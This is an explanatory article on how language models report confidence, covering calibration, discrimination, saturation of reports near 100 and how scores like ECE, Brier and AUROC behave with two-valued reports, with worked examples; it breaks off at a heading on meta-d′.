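# Binary and graded confidence reports from language models, and what a 0-or-100 report shows about self-knowledge

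## What a confidence report is and how it could show self-knowledge

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. It nearly always answers a factual question, and its wrong answers tend to read as smoothly as its right ones. Someone who wants to know which answers to rely on can ask the model how sure it is. The model's reply, which may be a number, a label, or a yes or no, is a confidence report. Researchers call the confidence that a model states in its output verbalised confidence.

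Developers can use confidence reports to hold back answers below some level of confidence, or to pass them to a person to check. The reports also bear on a more basic question, which is whether a model can tell, answer by answer, when it is right. Self-knowledge here means only that ability. A model could have it without any inner experience, and without looking inward in the way people believe they do.

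When asked to report their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, some models answer almost entirely with numbers at the two ends of the scale, and others almost always answer near the top. Such a model may have no idea when it is right, but its reports alone are not enough to establish this.

### The basic set-up

An experiment on confidence records the model's answer to each question, the confidence it reports, and whether the answer was right. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) used a single request in which the model had to answer and then give its confidence as a whole number between two bounds, with the lower bound meaning no confidence and the upper one absolute certainty. Other researchers wait for the answer and ask for the confidence in a follow-up message. Under the prompt in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026), the model must reply with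 only the probability that its guess is correct, as a number between 0.0 and 1.0. A person, a simple text match or a second language model then marks the answer right or wrong by comparing it with a reference answer. Any claim about self-knowledge has to be based on the resulting pairs of reported confidence and right-or-wrong mark.

Both the confidence report and the mark it is compared with can be wrong. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, checked 200 automatic marks by hand and agreed with 195. In the other five cases, the software had marked a correct mathematical answer wrong because of its formatting. A model that was sure of those answers would have wrongly appeared overconfident.

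Failure to extract confidence numbers distorted one model's results in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026), a collection of answers and 0-to-100 confidence reports from 33 models on 1,500 multiple-choice exam questions. When the software could not find a confidence number in a reply, it filled in 50, which happened for 980 of GPT-oss-120B's 1,500 replies. In the first version of the study, that model's confidence seemed to separate right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance (0.530, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On the 518 replies that contained a real number, the figure was 0.800.

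### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, reports 70% confidence each time, and gets 70 right. This model is perfectly calibrated on those questions. If a model reports several different confidence levels, we can group its answers by level and check the accuracy of each group. Calibration requires that P(right | confidence = p) = p for every value p that the model reports.

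The same reports can't be used to find the model's 30 mistakes, because every answer, right or wrong, has a confidence of 70. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of the particular numbers used. This model's reports are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination.

Another model might also get 70 out of 100 questions right, but report 90 on half of them and 50 on the other half. If it is right on 45 of the first 50 and 25 of the second 50, it is just as well calibrated. But a user who rechecked only the answers marked 50 would catch 25 of the 30 mistakes with half the work of rechecking everything.

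Confidence reports can also discriminate perfectly between right and wrong answers while being badly calibrated. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, imagine someone who reports 100 on every right answer and 99 on every wrong one. A cut between 99 and 100 sorts every answer correctly, but the person reports near-certainty in answers that are all wrong.

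For self-knowledge, a lack of discrimination is a more serious defect than poor calibration. Anyone with a sample of marked answers can find out how often the answers rated 99 are right and relabel them. Relabelling can't fix the constant 70, because any replacement number would still apply equally to right and wrong answers. Servajean and Servajean say that poor calibration leads a user to misread a confidence score, while a complete lack of discrimination leaves the score uninformative. To report 70 every time, a model needs to know only its average mark, which somebody else could have written into its instructions. Self-knowledge in the sense used here concerns particular answers, so it requires discrimination. Good calibration is a useful addition, but on its own it is not evidence of self-knowledge.

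Researchers often judge confidence by calibration alone, and the usual measures favour uninformative reports. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) notes that, on existing measures, a forecaster who always gives the average does at least as well as one who reports the true probabilities. Ghosh and colleagues found a similar result in small open models from the Qwen2.5 family. On 842 questions, they compared stated confidence, rescaled to fit observed accuracy, with the share of ten repeated answers that agreed. Stated confidence had the smaller calibration error, 0.037 against 0.070, but about half the power to separate right answers from wrong ones, because it stayed near the average accuracy.

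A model's discrimination score may rise without an improvement in self-knowledge. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, Cacioli found an increase from 0.565 to 0.771 between two of Google's open models, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, and from 0.708 to 0.798 between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5. Cacioli also looked at the questions that each older model had got wrong with a confidence of 70 or more. The newer Gemma answered 83% of them correctly, but its confidence on the ones it still got wrong was less than three points lower. The newer Opus answered only 35% correctly, but its confidence on the remaining errors fell from 89 to 81. Gemma mostly got better at answering the questions, so only the change in Opus, which became less confident in its remaining errors, looks like an improvement in self-knowledge.

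### Where a confidence figure comes from

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) distinguishes three ways to get a confidence figure from a model. The first is verbalised confidence, which the model writes out. The second uses token probabilities. Before a model outputs a word such as "True", it assigns that word a probability, and a researcher with access to the probability can treat it as the confidence. The third puts the same question to the model many times and uses the share of replies that agree.

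Strictly, the model reports only the written figure. An outsider infers the other figures from the model's behavior, and they matter here because they can disagree with the written one. In their review *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, Steyvers and Peters (2025) conclude that token probabilities tend to distinguish correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence does. If so, the model has some information about correctness that its stated confidence does not convey.

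This ranking does not hold in every study, though. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared the methods on 50 hard science questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Correctness had a correlation of 0.31 with agreement among samples, 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.19 with token probabilities, but with so few questions the differences could easily be noise.

### Early work, 2022 and 2023

A handful of papers developed the main ways of asking a model for its confidence. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic studied models of up to 52 billion parameters. They had a model answer a question, showed it its own answer, and asked whether that answer was true or false. The format allowed only two replies, but the researchers measured the probability that the model gave to "True", which they called P(True). For the largest model,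 answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers overall.

The same team trained models to predict from the question alone whether they would answer it correctly. In one early variant, the model stated this prediction in words, in steps of ten from 0% to 100%, but the researchers set that variant aside after seeing no major gains. They also raised the concern, still unresolved, that a model that predicts well may have learned only which questions are hard in general, and nothing about itself. As a partial check, they compared two models of similar ability with different training data. Each predicted its own successes somewhat better than it predicted the other's, which is limited evidence of self-knowledge.

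In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to answer arithmetic problems and then write its confidence in each answer as either a percentage or one of five words. They set the target confidence to the model's average accuracy on that type of problem, so an easy multiplication could have a low target because most multiplications of its type were hard for the model.

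They then tested the trained model on new kinds of problem and compared it with a baseline that always gave the same probability. On problems with several correct answers, the model's stated percentages had a mean squared error of 22.0, against 34.1 for the baseline. On multiplication and division, the model did no better than the baseline, with an error of 15.5 against 15.3.

Chat models had by then been trained on human ratings, and there were signs that this made their token probabilities less well calibrated. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 to give up to four guesses with a probability for each, or to express their confidence with a phrase from a list ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". The stated figures were usually better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated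 answers, often with half the calibration error.

Discrimination improved much less than calibration. For ChatGPT on science exam questions, asking for four guesses cut the calibration error from 0.256 to 0.065, but a score for how well the confidence identified the answers worth keeping rose only from 0.752 to 0.763.

Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, asked five models for a percentage under several prompts. One prompt had the model reason step by step first, and another presented the answer in a fresh conversation and asked how likely it was to be correct. Like the model that always reports 70, GPT-4 gave the same figure every time when it reasoned step by step through grade-school maths problems. It reported 100% confidence on every problem and was right on 93.6%. Its calibration error was 0.064, which is close to ideal, but because the reports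 were identical, they could not help anyone find its mistakes. Agreement among repeated answers was a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones. With the older GPT-3.5 on the same kind of problem, discrimination was 0.927 using agreement among five answers, compared with 0.548 using one stated figure.

### Three meanings of "binary confidence"

Some confidence reports are binary because the format allows only two replies. Twenty of the models in Cacioli's atlas took a separate test in which they had to keep or withdraw each answer after giving it. Ghosh and colleagues let models answer or pass, with a penalty for wrong answers. Reports in such formats cannot show whether the model could have graded its confidence more finely.

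In other experiments, the format is graded but the model uses only the two ends of the scale, or some other pair of values. Ghosh and colleagues offered five labels, from CERTAIN to NO_IDEA, to the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has not been trained to follow instructions, and it used essentially only those two. Servajean and Servajean found that Mistral-Medium, a commercial model, used about two points of a five-point scale in part of their tests, and they note that this can happen even when discrimination is as good as possible. For example, a model that reported 100 on every right answer and 0 on every wrong one would use only two values and have perfect self-knowledge. Whether two-valued reports show self-knowledge therefore depends on which answers receive each value.

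Other models give nearly the same value every time, usually at the top of the scale, which is called saturation. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) put 524 trivia questions to seven small open models and asked for confidence as a percentage from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the reports were 95 or higher, and two models never went below 50. Such reports are hardly more useful for finding mistakes than the constant 70, and they are also badly calibrated unless the model is almost always right. Cacioli does not claim that these models hold no information about their own correctness. The experiment tested one plain way of asking for a number, and a richer prompt might bring out more.

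The same models can show more than one of these patterns, depending on what they are asked. Ghosh and colleagues collected 15,000 confidence reports on a 0-to-100 scale, and 13,121 were 90 or higher. Yet when the same models could decline to answer the same questions, they declined 26.8% of the ones they had rated that highly. Their decisions about whether to answer varied between questions even though their reported confidence barely did. The rate of declining doesn't show whether they declined the right questions.

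## How models use a scale from 0 to 100

On a scale from 0 to 100, models mostly report a few high round numbers out of the 101 possible values. Dai and Wang gave six models about 3,100 questions from three tests, which covered general exam questions, grade-school maths problems, and questions that invite common misconceptions. Averaged over the three tests, each model used between 15 and 28 different values, and its three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports.

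| Model | Most common report | Share of all reports | Share of the top three values | Right when giving the most common report | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 85% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 79% | 76% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 83% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 76% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 79% | 78% |
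| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 71% | 68% |

The prompt defined 100 as absolute certainty. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported exactly 100 on 68.4% of the questions and was right on 79% of those. It was right on 78% of all the questions, so a user who saw a 100 learned almost nothing about whether that answer was right. A model with the same accuracy and good self-knowledge could have reported 100 just as often and been right every time. For the other five models, accuracy at the most common value was only three or four percentage points above overall accuracy.

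Gemini's reports below 100 did carry some information on one of the tests. On the misconception questions, it was right on 75% of the answers it rated 100 and 70% overall, so it was right on only about 58% of the rest. On the exam questions, it was right on 83% of the answers it rated 100 and, by the same calculation, about 80% of the rest.

The exact figures may be unreliable. Gemini's accuracies on the three tests average 76%, not 78%. Its 75% on grade-school maths is also oddly low for a recent model, since GPT-4 got 93.6% of such problems right in Xiong and colleagues' 2023 study.

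Other researchers have found the same concentration, though. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Qwen3-32B labeled sentences from film reviews as positive or negative and gave its confidence in each label. It used eight different values on the whole test, none below 60, and more than half of its reports were 95. It never used more than 12 values on any of the study's four tasks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly. When Dai and Wang gave the scale irregular end points, the preference for round numbers weakened but persisted.

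### The pile-up at the top

The few round numbers that models favour are mostly at the top of the scale, so their reports are saturated as well as limited to a few values. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers to each of a large set of maths problems from three recent open models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the confidence reports were below 50%, and reports on wrong answers were also concentrated at high values.

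Cacioli's study of seven small open models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, is the most careful test of saturation. The software always chose the most probable next piece of text, so the results show each model's default reply to a plain request for a percentage.

Cacioli registered the predictions before collecting the data. One was that an average of more than 60% of each model's reports would be 95 or higher. The actual average was 91.7%, and the lowest figure for any model was 72.4%. Another prediction was that at least four of the seven models would fail a screening test for validity, and all seven did.

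The screening test is based on a practice from clinical questionnaires, where psychologists check that a person's responses are usable before interpreting the scores. Cacioli counted reports of 50 or more as high and those below 50 as low. A model failed if more than 95% of its reports fell in the same category, or if nearly all its wrong answers received high confidence. Two models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, never reported confidence below 50. Their confidence is constant, as Cacioli describes it, only after the split at 50, which treats a 60 and a 100 as the same report.

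Cacioli calls this a failure of validity, not calibration, because recalibration couldn't fix it. Recalibration relabels the numbers, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones that received the same report, as with the model that always reports 70.

In the same study, Cacioli also computed the type-2 AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A model that always reports the same confidence scores 0.5. The seven models scored between 0.527 and 0.683, so their reports were somewhat better than a constant report at separating right answers from wrong ones.

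A small example shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong. It reports 100 on 92 of them and a lower number on the other eight, all of which are wrong. There are 60 × 40 = 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 480 of these pairs, and the other 1,920 are ties, which count as half. The AUROC is therefore (480 + 960) / 2,400 = 0.60. Every low report marks a mistake, but the model reports 100 on the other 32 mistakes, just as it does on its right answers. Cacioli gives a similar explanation, that the scores depend on the small minority of reports below the ceiling, and that someone running a system can do little with a signal that is the same for up to 97% of answers.

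Those exceptions were not random, since average confidence across the models varied with the difficulty of the question, with a correlation of 0.50. The reports therefore contained some information, but being less sure of hard questions is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than being able to pick out one's own mistakes.

The screening test also rejects some models whose reports separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. A model that reports 100 when it is right and 99 when it is wrong fails because all its reports are above 50. A model that reports 100 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong fails because it uses only two distinct values and the test requires at least three. Failing the test therefore doesn't establish that a model lacks self-knowledge. For these seven models, the low AUROC scores are better evidence that the reports carried little information.

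Cacioli also tried replacing the number with ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Far fewer reports were at the top of the scale, but the models largely stopped answering correctly. With the numeric prompt, most of them had been right on 59% to 76% of the questions. With the phrases, five of the seven models fell to between 0.2% and 4.2%. Llama 3.1 8B still got 65.2% right, but the software could parse only 30.7% of its replies.

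The prompt's wording may explain the collapse. It told the models to classify their confidence in "the answer above", with no reasoning or explanation, before they had answered anything. A model that followed it literally would have named a confidence level and skipped the question. The result is therefore very weak evidence about whether using phrases can make models' confidence reports more spread out.

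Saturation also occurs in larger models. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gave Google's Gemma 4 31B ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard exam-style test. After each answer, Kumaran made a separate request for a whole number from 0 to 100, with 70 defined as moderately confident and 100 as totally certain. More than 98% of the reports were 100. The four models in this part of the study answered between 29% and 49% of the MMLU-Pro questions correctly, so Gemma's average confidence must have been at least 48 points higher than its accuracy.

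Kumaran left these reports out of the analysis of numeric confidence because they hardly varied. When the same model chose from ten labels instead, its reports varied with its later decisions to keep or withdraw an answer. The repeated 100s therefore resulted from the numeric format, which missed differences in confidence that the model could report with labels.

### Why the same reports look worse on hard tests

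Researchers usually measure overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy. If a model reports 95 on every question, its average confidence is always 95, so its measured overconfidence depends only on its accuracy on the test. It is 3 points underconfident if it gets 98% of the questions right, 15 points overconfident at 80%, and 65 points overconfident at 30%, though its reports are equally uninformative in all three cases.

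Something close to this happened to Llama 3.1 70B in Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, a pre-registered study of 11 models. On science questions, it was right 95.4% of the time with an average confidence of 94.7%, which looks like excellent calibration. On logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, it was right 38.4% of the time with an average confidence of 89.5%. Its accuracy had fallen by 57 points and its confidence by five. (The logic set was small, with 86 questions after cleaning.)

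Very hard tests produce the largest expected calibration errors, which measure the average gap between confidence and accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, had an accuracy of 15.7% and an expected calibration error of 0.783 on MMLU-Pro. A model with that accuracy would get the same error by reporting 94 every time. Much of the error reflects the difficulty of the test, though it is still alarming for anyone relying on the model.

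Training a model to report its confidence more accurately doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward that penalised miscalibrated reports, then compared two maths tests of different difficulty. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder test, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

To study difficulty more directly, Michael and colleagues built LifeEval. Each question gives a model an American's sex and an age the person has already reached, and the model guesses the age at which the person will die. It then states how likely its guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the real probability for any guess, and the researchers can make the task harder or easier by changing only the margin.

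With a margin of one year, the models reported an average confidence of 34.2%, but the real probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they reported 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%. They were overconfident on the hardest version and underconfident on the easiest. Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence changes less than accuracy does as difficulty varies.

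The researchers measured how strongly each model showed the effect by fitting a line to its overconfidence against question difficulty. A slope near 1 means confidence hardly changes with difficulty, and a slope of 0 means overconfidence is the same at every level of difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older model, had a slope of 0.996 and an average confidence of 79.8%, so a model's reports can be nearly constant without being at the very top of the scale. The average slope was 0.168 for the five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and 0.732 for the other six.

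The reasoning models also used the scale more finely. Only 18% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's LifeEval reports and 29% of DeepSeek-R1's were multiples of five, while several of the other models reported only multiples of five. Some of this precision may come from memory, since about 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies and about 71% of DeepSeek-R1's showed strong signs of drawing on the life tables. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a slope of only 0.180 and almost none of its replies showed such signs.

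LifeEval shows that some models can produce graded reports that closely follow the real odds. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because the difficulty is visible in the question. A guess is more likely to be within 20 years of the right answer than within one, and a model can use that fact without any information about its own reliability.

Saturation doesn't explain the underconfidence on easy tests. A model that always reports 95 can be underconfident by at most five points, but OpenAI's o3 was right on 98.1% of the science questions with an average confidence of 82.7%. The format may be part of the reason. On the multiple-choice tests, Michael and colleagues asked for a probability for every option, adding up to 1, so any probability a model gave to the other options lowered its confidence in its chosen answer.

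### Reports at both ends

Reports cluster near 100 much more often than they split into many near 0 and many near 100, with few between. This is partly because a model normally gives, and then rates, the answer it finds most likely. On a four-option question, that answer must have a probability of at least 25%, so a report of 0 would make no sense unless the model's assessment had changed since it answered. On an open question, a very low report can be reasonable, but it would mean the model had given an answer it rated as almost certainly wrong.

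Models' ratings cluster most clearly at the two ends of the scale in a different task, where they rate how likely a statement is, given a short everyday scenario. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), many of the human ratings on this task were middling, but models rarely gave such ratings. GPT-5 was less extreme than the other models.

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, found a similar tendency with statements about scenes from image captions, and counted how many probabilities were at most 5% or at least 95%. When Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one, the share of these extreme reports fell in all 15 set-ups tested, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. This means that in at least one set-up, more than a third of the single estimates were within five points of 0 or 100. The measure combines both ends of the scale, so it doesn't show how many reports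 were near 0 and how many were near 100.

These results are closer to saturation than they look. If a model gives a statement a probability of 3%, it is in effect 97% confident that the statement is false. If asked whether the statement is true and how sure it is of its answer, the model could say "no" with a confidence of 97. Ratings that cluster near 0 and 100 when a model judges statements can therefore cluster near 100 when it rates its own answers.

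A split should be easier to find when a model rates answers that it did not choose. Michael and colleagues ran such a test by presenting models with ready-made answers, about half of them false, as if the models had written them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average confidence was 60.1%, and every report was a multiple of five. That average could come from a split or from many middling reports. Claude Sonnet 4's average confidence was still 95.7%, although only 52.1% of the answers it rated were true.

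Token probabilities can also cluster near 0 and 1, for a reason that has little to do with self-knowledge. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes models that reason in writing before labelling content. Such a model has often already written its conclusion by the time it reaches the label. The probability of a given label is then close to 0 or 1, and mostly reflects what the model has just written.

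When models give numeric confidence in their own answers, studies show the reports clustering near the top of the scale far more clearly than splitting between 0 and 100. Training can strengthen this clustering. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a model was rewarded only for right answers, and its confidence reports moved towards 1.0 whether or not it was right. The closest case to a true split in models' reports about their own answers is a base model in Ghosh and colleagues' study that used only CERTAIN and NO_IDEA out of five labels, but those labels were words rather than numbers.

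A split between reports of 0 and reports of 100 would not necessarily be a mistake. When Wang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of their training questions, 61% of the answers belonged to questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. On those questions, a report of 100 or 0 would match the model's record.

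## Scoring a report that takes only two values

When a model reports only 0 or 100, four counts contain all the evidence its reports offer about self-knowledge: the number of right and wrong answers that received each value. Researchers compute several scores from these counts, and the scores can rank the same models in opposite orders. A worked example shows where the differences come from.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. It reports 100 on 650 of its right answers and 150 of its wrong ones. It reports 0 on the remaining 50 right answers and 150 wrong ones.

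| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 100 | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Reports 0 | 50 | 150 | 200 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014), a guide to measuring how well people judge their own answers, starts from the same table. Psychologists call the original task type 1 and judging one's own answer type 2, so the 650 right answers rated 100 are type-2 hits and the 150 wrong answers rated 100 are type-2 false alarms. Below, a, b, c and d stand for the four cells in reading order (650, 150, 50 and 150), and N for the total.

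Calibration measures are based on the accuracy in each row. The model is right on 650 of the 800 answers it rates 100 (81.25%) and on 50 of the 200 it rates 0 (25%). The AUROC is based on the share of each column that received a 100. This share is 650 of the 700 right answers, a type-2 hit rate of 0.929, and 150 of the 300 wrong answers, a type-2 false-alarm rate of 0.50.

### Three scores that become one

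To compute the expected calibration error, a researcher sorts the answers into groups by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

Dai and Wang used ten groups of equal width and also tried fifteen. When every report is either 0% or 100%, the number of groups doesn't matter as long as there are at least two, because the two values always fall in different groups. In the example, the answers rated 100% have a gap of 0.1875 and those rated 0% have a gap of 0.25, so the ECE is 0.8 × 0.1875 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.20.

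The Brier score is the average of (confidence − correctness)², where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When confidence is also limited to 0 and 1, each squared difference is 0 if the model judged its answer correctly and 1 if it didn't. The model misjudged 200 of its 1,000 answers, so its Brier score is also 0.20.

When every rating is 0 or 100, the ECE and the Brier score both equal the share of mistaken self-assessments. The answers rated 100 contribute (a + b)/N × b/(a + b) = b/N to the ECE, and the answers rated 0 contribute (c + d)/N × c/(c + d) = c/N, so the ECE is (b + c)/N. The Brier score is the average squared error, which is also (b + c)/N because each mistake has a squared error of 1 and every other answer has a squared error of 0.

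A model that reports only 0 or 100 is therefore calibrated only if it never misjudges an answer. Calibration usually guarantees much less, as in the earlier example of the model that always reports 70. But if a two-value model uses both values and its ECE is exactly zero, it gives 100 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one, so it also discriminates perfectly.

A small ECE above zero proves very little, though, as GPT-4's constant reports of 100 on grade-school maths problems showed. It has to be compared with the score a constant report would get. In the example, always reporting 100 would give 300 mistaken self-assessments, and the model made 200, a third fewer.

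The usual measure of overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. The model's average confidence is 80% and its accuracy is 70%, so it is overconfident by 10 points. This is half its ECE because the 50 right answers rated 0 cancel out 50 of the wrong answers rated 100. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the measure would be zero no matter how many errors there were.

The Brier score for a single answer is at most 1, but the logarithmic score has no upper limit. It equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the report gave to the actual outcome. A report of 100 on a wrong answer gives the actual outcome a probability of 0, and −ln(0) is infinite. One such answer among 1,000 makes the average score infinite, regardless of the other 999.

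A researcher can avoid this by treating 100 as 99 and 0 as 1, but the choice of replacement largely determines the result. The model's average logarithmic score, where lower is better, is 0.93 with 99 and 1, and 1.38 with 99.9 and 0.1. Always reporting 70 scores 0.61, so the informative model does worse than the uninformative one with either replacement. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both proper scoring rules, under which a reporter gets the best expected score by stating its true probability. Under the logarithmic score, an exact 100 makes sense only for an answer that cannot be wrong. Developers can also use both scores as training rewards.

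### Discrimination from one pair of rates

The type-2 AUROC is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher report, with ties counted as half. The example has 700 × 300 = 210,000 such pairs. The right answer has the higher report in 650 × 150 = 97,500 of them. The reports tie at 100 in another 97,500 pairs and at 0 in 7,500. The AUROC is therefore (97,500 + 105,000/2) / 210,000 = 0.714.

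The same steps work for any two-valued report. Let H be the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The right answer wins with probability H(1 − F), and the two tie with probability HF + (1 − H)(1 − F). Adding half the ties to the wins gives

AUROC = (1 + H − F) / 2

which is (1 + 0.929 − 0.50)/2 = 0.714 here. If the model always gives the same report, H and F are equal and the AUROC is 0.5. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, proved the same result in the language of medical testing, where it is the average of sensitivity (H) and specificity (1 − F).

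The half credit for ties makes a large difference when half of all pairs are ties. Without it, the example would score H(1 − F) = 0.464, which looks worse than chance. Muschelli ran one small table through several statistics programs. Most gave 0.604, but one Stata command left out the ties and gave 0.364.

Muschelli's other concern is the ROC curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible cut-off for high confidence. The AUROC is the area under this curve. A two-valued report has only one useful cut-off, so it gives only one real point, which software joins to the corners of the plot with straight lines. The lines suggest a choice of hit and false-alarm rates that aren't available from the report alone. Someone using the model in the example could reach the other points only by adding randomness, such as by rechecking a random half of the answers rated 100.

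### What relabelling can and cannot repair

Fleming and Lau give a formula that splits the Brier score into three parts, so that it equals uncertainty plus reliability minus resolution.

| Part | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | accuracy × (1 − accuracy) | 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 |
| Reliability | Σ (n_g / N) × (confidence_g − accuracy_g)² | 0.8 × 0.1875² + 0.2 × 0.25² = 0.041 |
| Resolution | Σ (n_g / N) × (accuracy_g − overall accuracy)² | 0.8 × 0.1125² + 0.2 × 0.45² = 0.051 |

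Uncertainty depends only on how many questions the model gets right. Despite its name, reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution is the part that bears on self-knowledge, because it is above zero only if some groups of answers are more accurate than others. The total is 0.21 + 0.041 − 0.051 = 0.20, as before.

With two values, the resolution is the share of answers rated high, times the share rated low, times the squared difference in accuracy between the two groups. It is therefore small if the model rarely uses one of the values. A model that reported 0 on only ten of its answers, all of them wrong, would have a resolution of 0.005, about a tenth of the figure in the example.

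Fleming and Lau's formula for resolution uses the reported numbers only to sort answers into groups, so two values are enough for the highest possible resolution if one is given to every right answer and the other to every wrong one. Their description of resolution in words, as the variance of the probability assessments, could suggest that a reporter needs many different values to score well. They also remark that more diverse ratings would raise the resolution of an imagined person who is right 60% of the time and reports 90 on every right answer and 80 on every wrong one. By their formula, that person's resolution is already 0.24, which equals the uncertainty and is the highest possible.

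Suppose someone with a set of marked answers relabels the example model's reports, replacing each 100 with 81.25 and each 0 with 25. On these 1,000 answers, reliability falls to zero and the Brier score falls to 0.21 − 0.051 = 0.159. The fit would be a little worse on new questions. The AUROC stays at 0.714 because the same 800 answers still have the higher value. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that no relabelling that keeps the order of the values can change the AUROC.

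| Reporter | ECE | Brier score | Logarithmic score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports 100 or 0, as in the example | 0.20 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.714 |
| The same reports relabelled as 81 and 25 | 0 | 0.159 | 0.50 | 0.714 |
| Always reports 70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.5 |
| Always reports 100 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.5 |

Before relabelling, the constant 70 looks much better than the informative model on ECE, and their Brier scores are nearly equal. Afterwards, the informative model's Brier score is better by 0.051, which is exactly the model's resolution. The relabelling is not evidence of self-knowledge, because the person who marked the answers supplied the new numbers. The model's contribution was to sort the answers into a group that is 81% right and a group that is 25% right.

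The same split clarifies a result from Ghosh and colleagues, who compared stated confidence with agreement among repeated answers. Agreement had the larger calibration error, and its reliability term was worse by 0.006. But its resolution was better by 0.032, so its Brier score was lower, at 0.147 against 0.171.

### Type-2 d′

A cautious reporter and a bold one could have the same information about their answers and still produce different tables, because they set different thresholds for reporting high confidence. Psychologists call a reporter's general tendency toward high or low confidence metacognitive bias, and some of their measures are designed to remove its effect.

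Type-2 d′ does so by assuming that every answer comes with some internal strength of evidence. The strengths follow one bell curve for right answers and another, equally wide, for wrong ones, and the model reports 100 when the strength passes a cut. The distance between the centres of the curves, in units of their width, is then

type-2 d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard bell curve. In the example, z(0.929) = 1.47 and z(0.50) = 0, so d′ is 1.47. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) applies this measure to models' yes-or-no replies about whether they know an answer, with 0 as chance and 2.5 or more as near-perfect.

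The assumption about the curves can't be checked with a single cut, because a single cut gives only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate, and two equally wide curves can fit any such pair exactly. If the assumption holds, the area under the full curve through the example's one point is 0.85, compared with 0.714 under the straight lines, and this large difference comes entirely from the assumed shape.

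In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) tested the assumption on token probabilities, which take many values and so can be split at many thresholds. In four small open models, the curve for wrong answers was 0.78 to 1.18 times as wide as the curve for right answers. If the width ratio behind the two-valued report could be anywhere in that range, the area would be between 0.83 and 0.88.

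Fleming and Lau advise against type-2 d′ for a more basic reason. If the evidence in the original task follows two equally wide bell curves, the evidence for right and wrong answers cannot also follow two such curves. Simulations by other researchers showed that type-2 d′ therefore changes with a reporter's willingness to express high confidence, which is the influence it was meant to remove.

### Meta-d′

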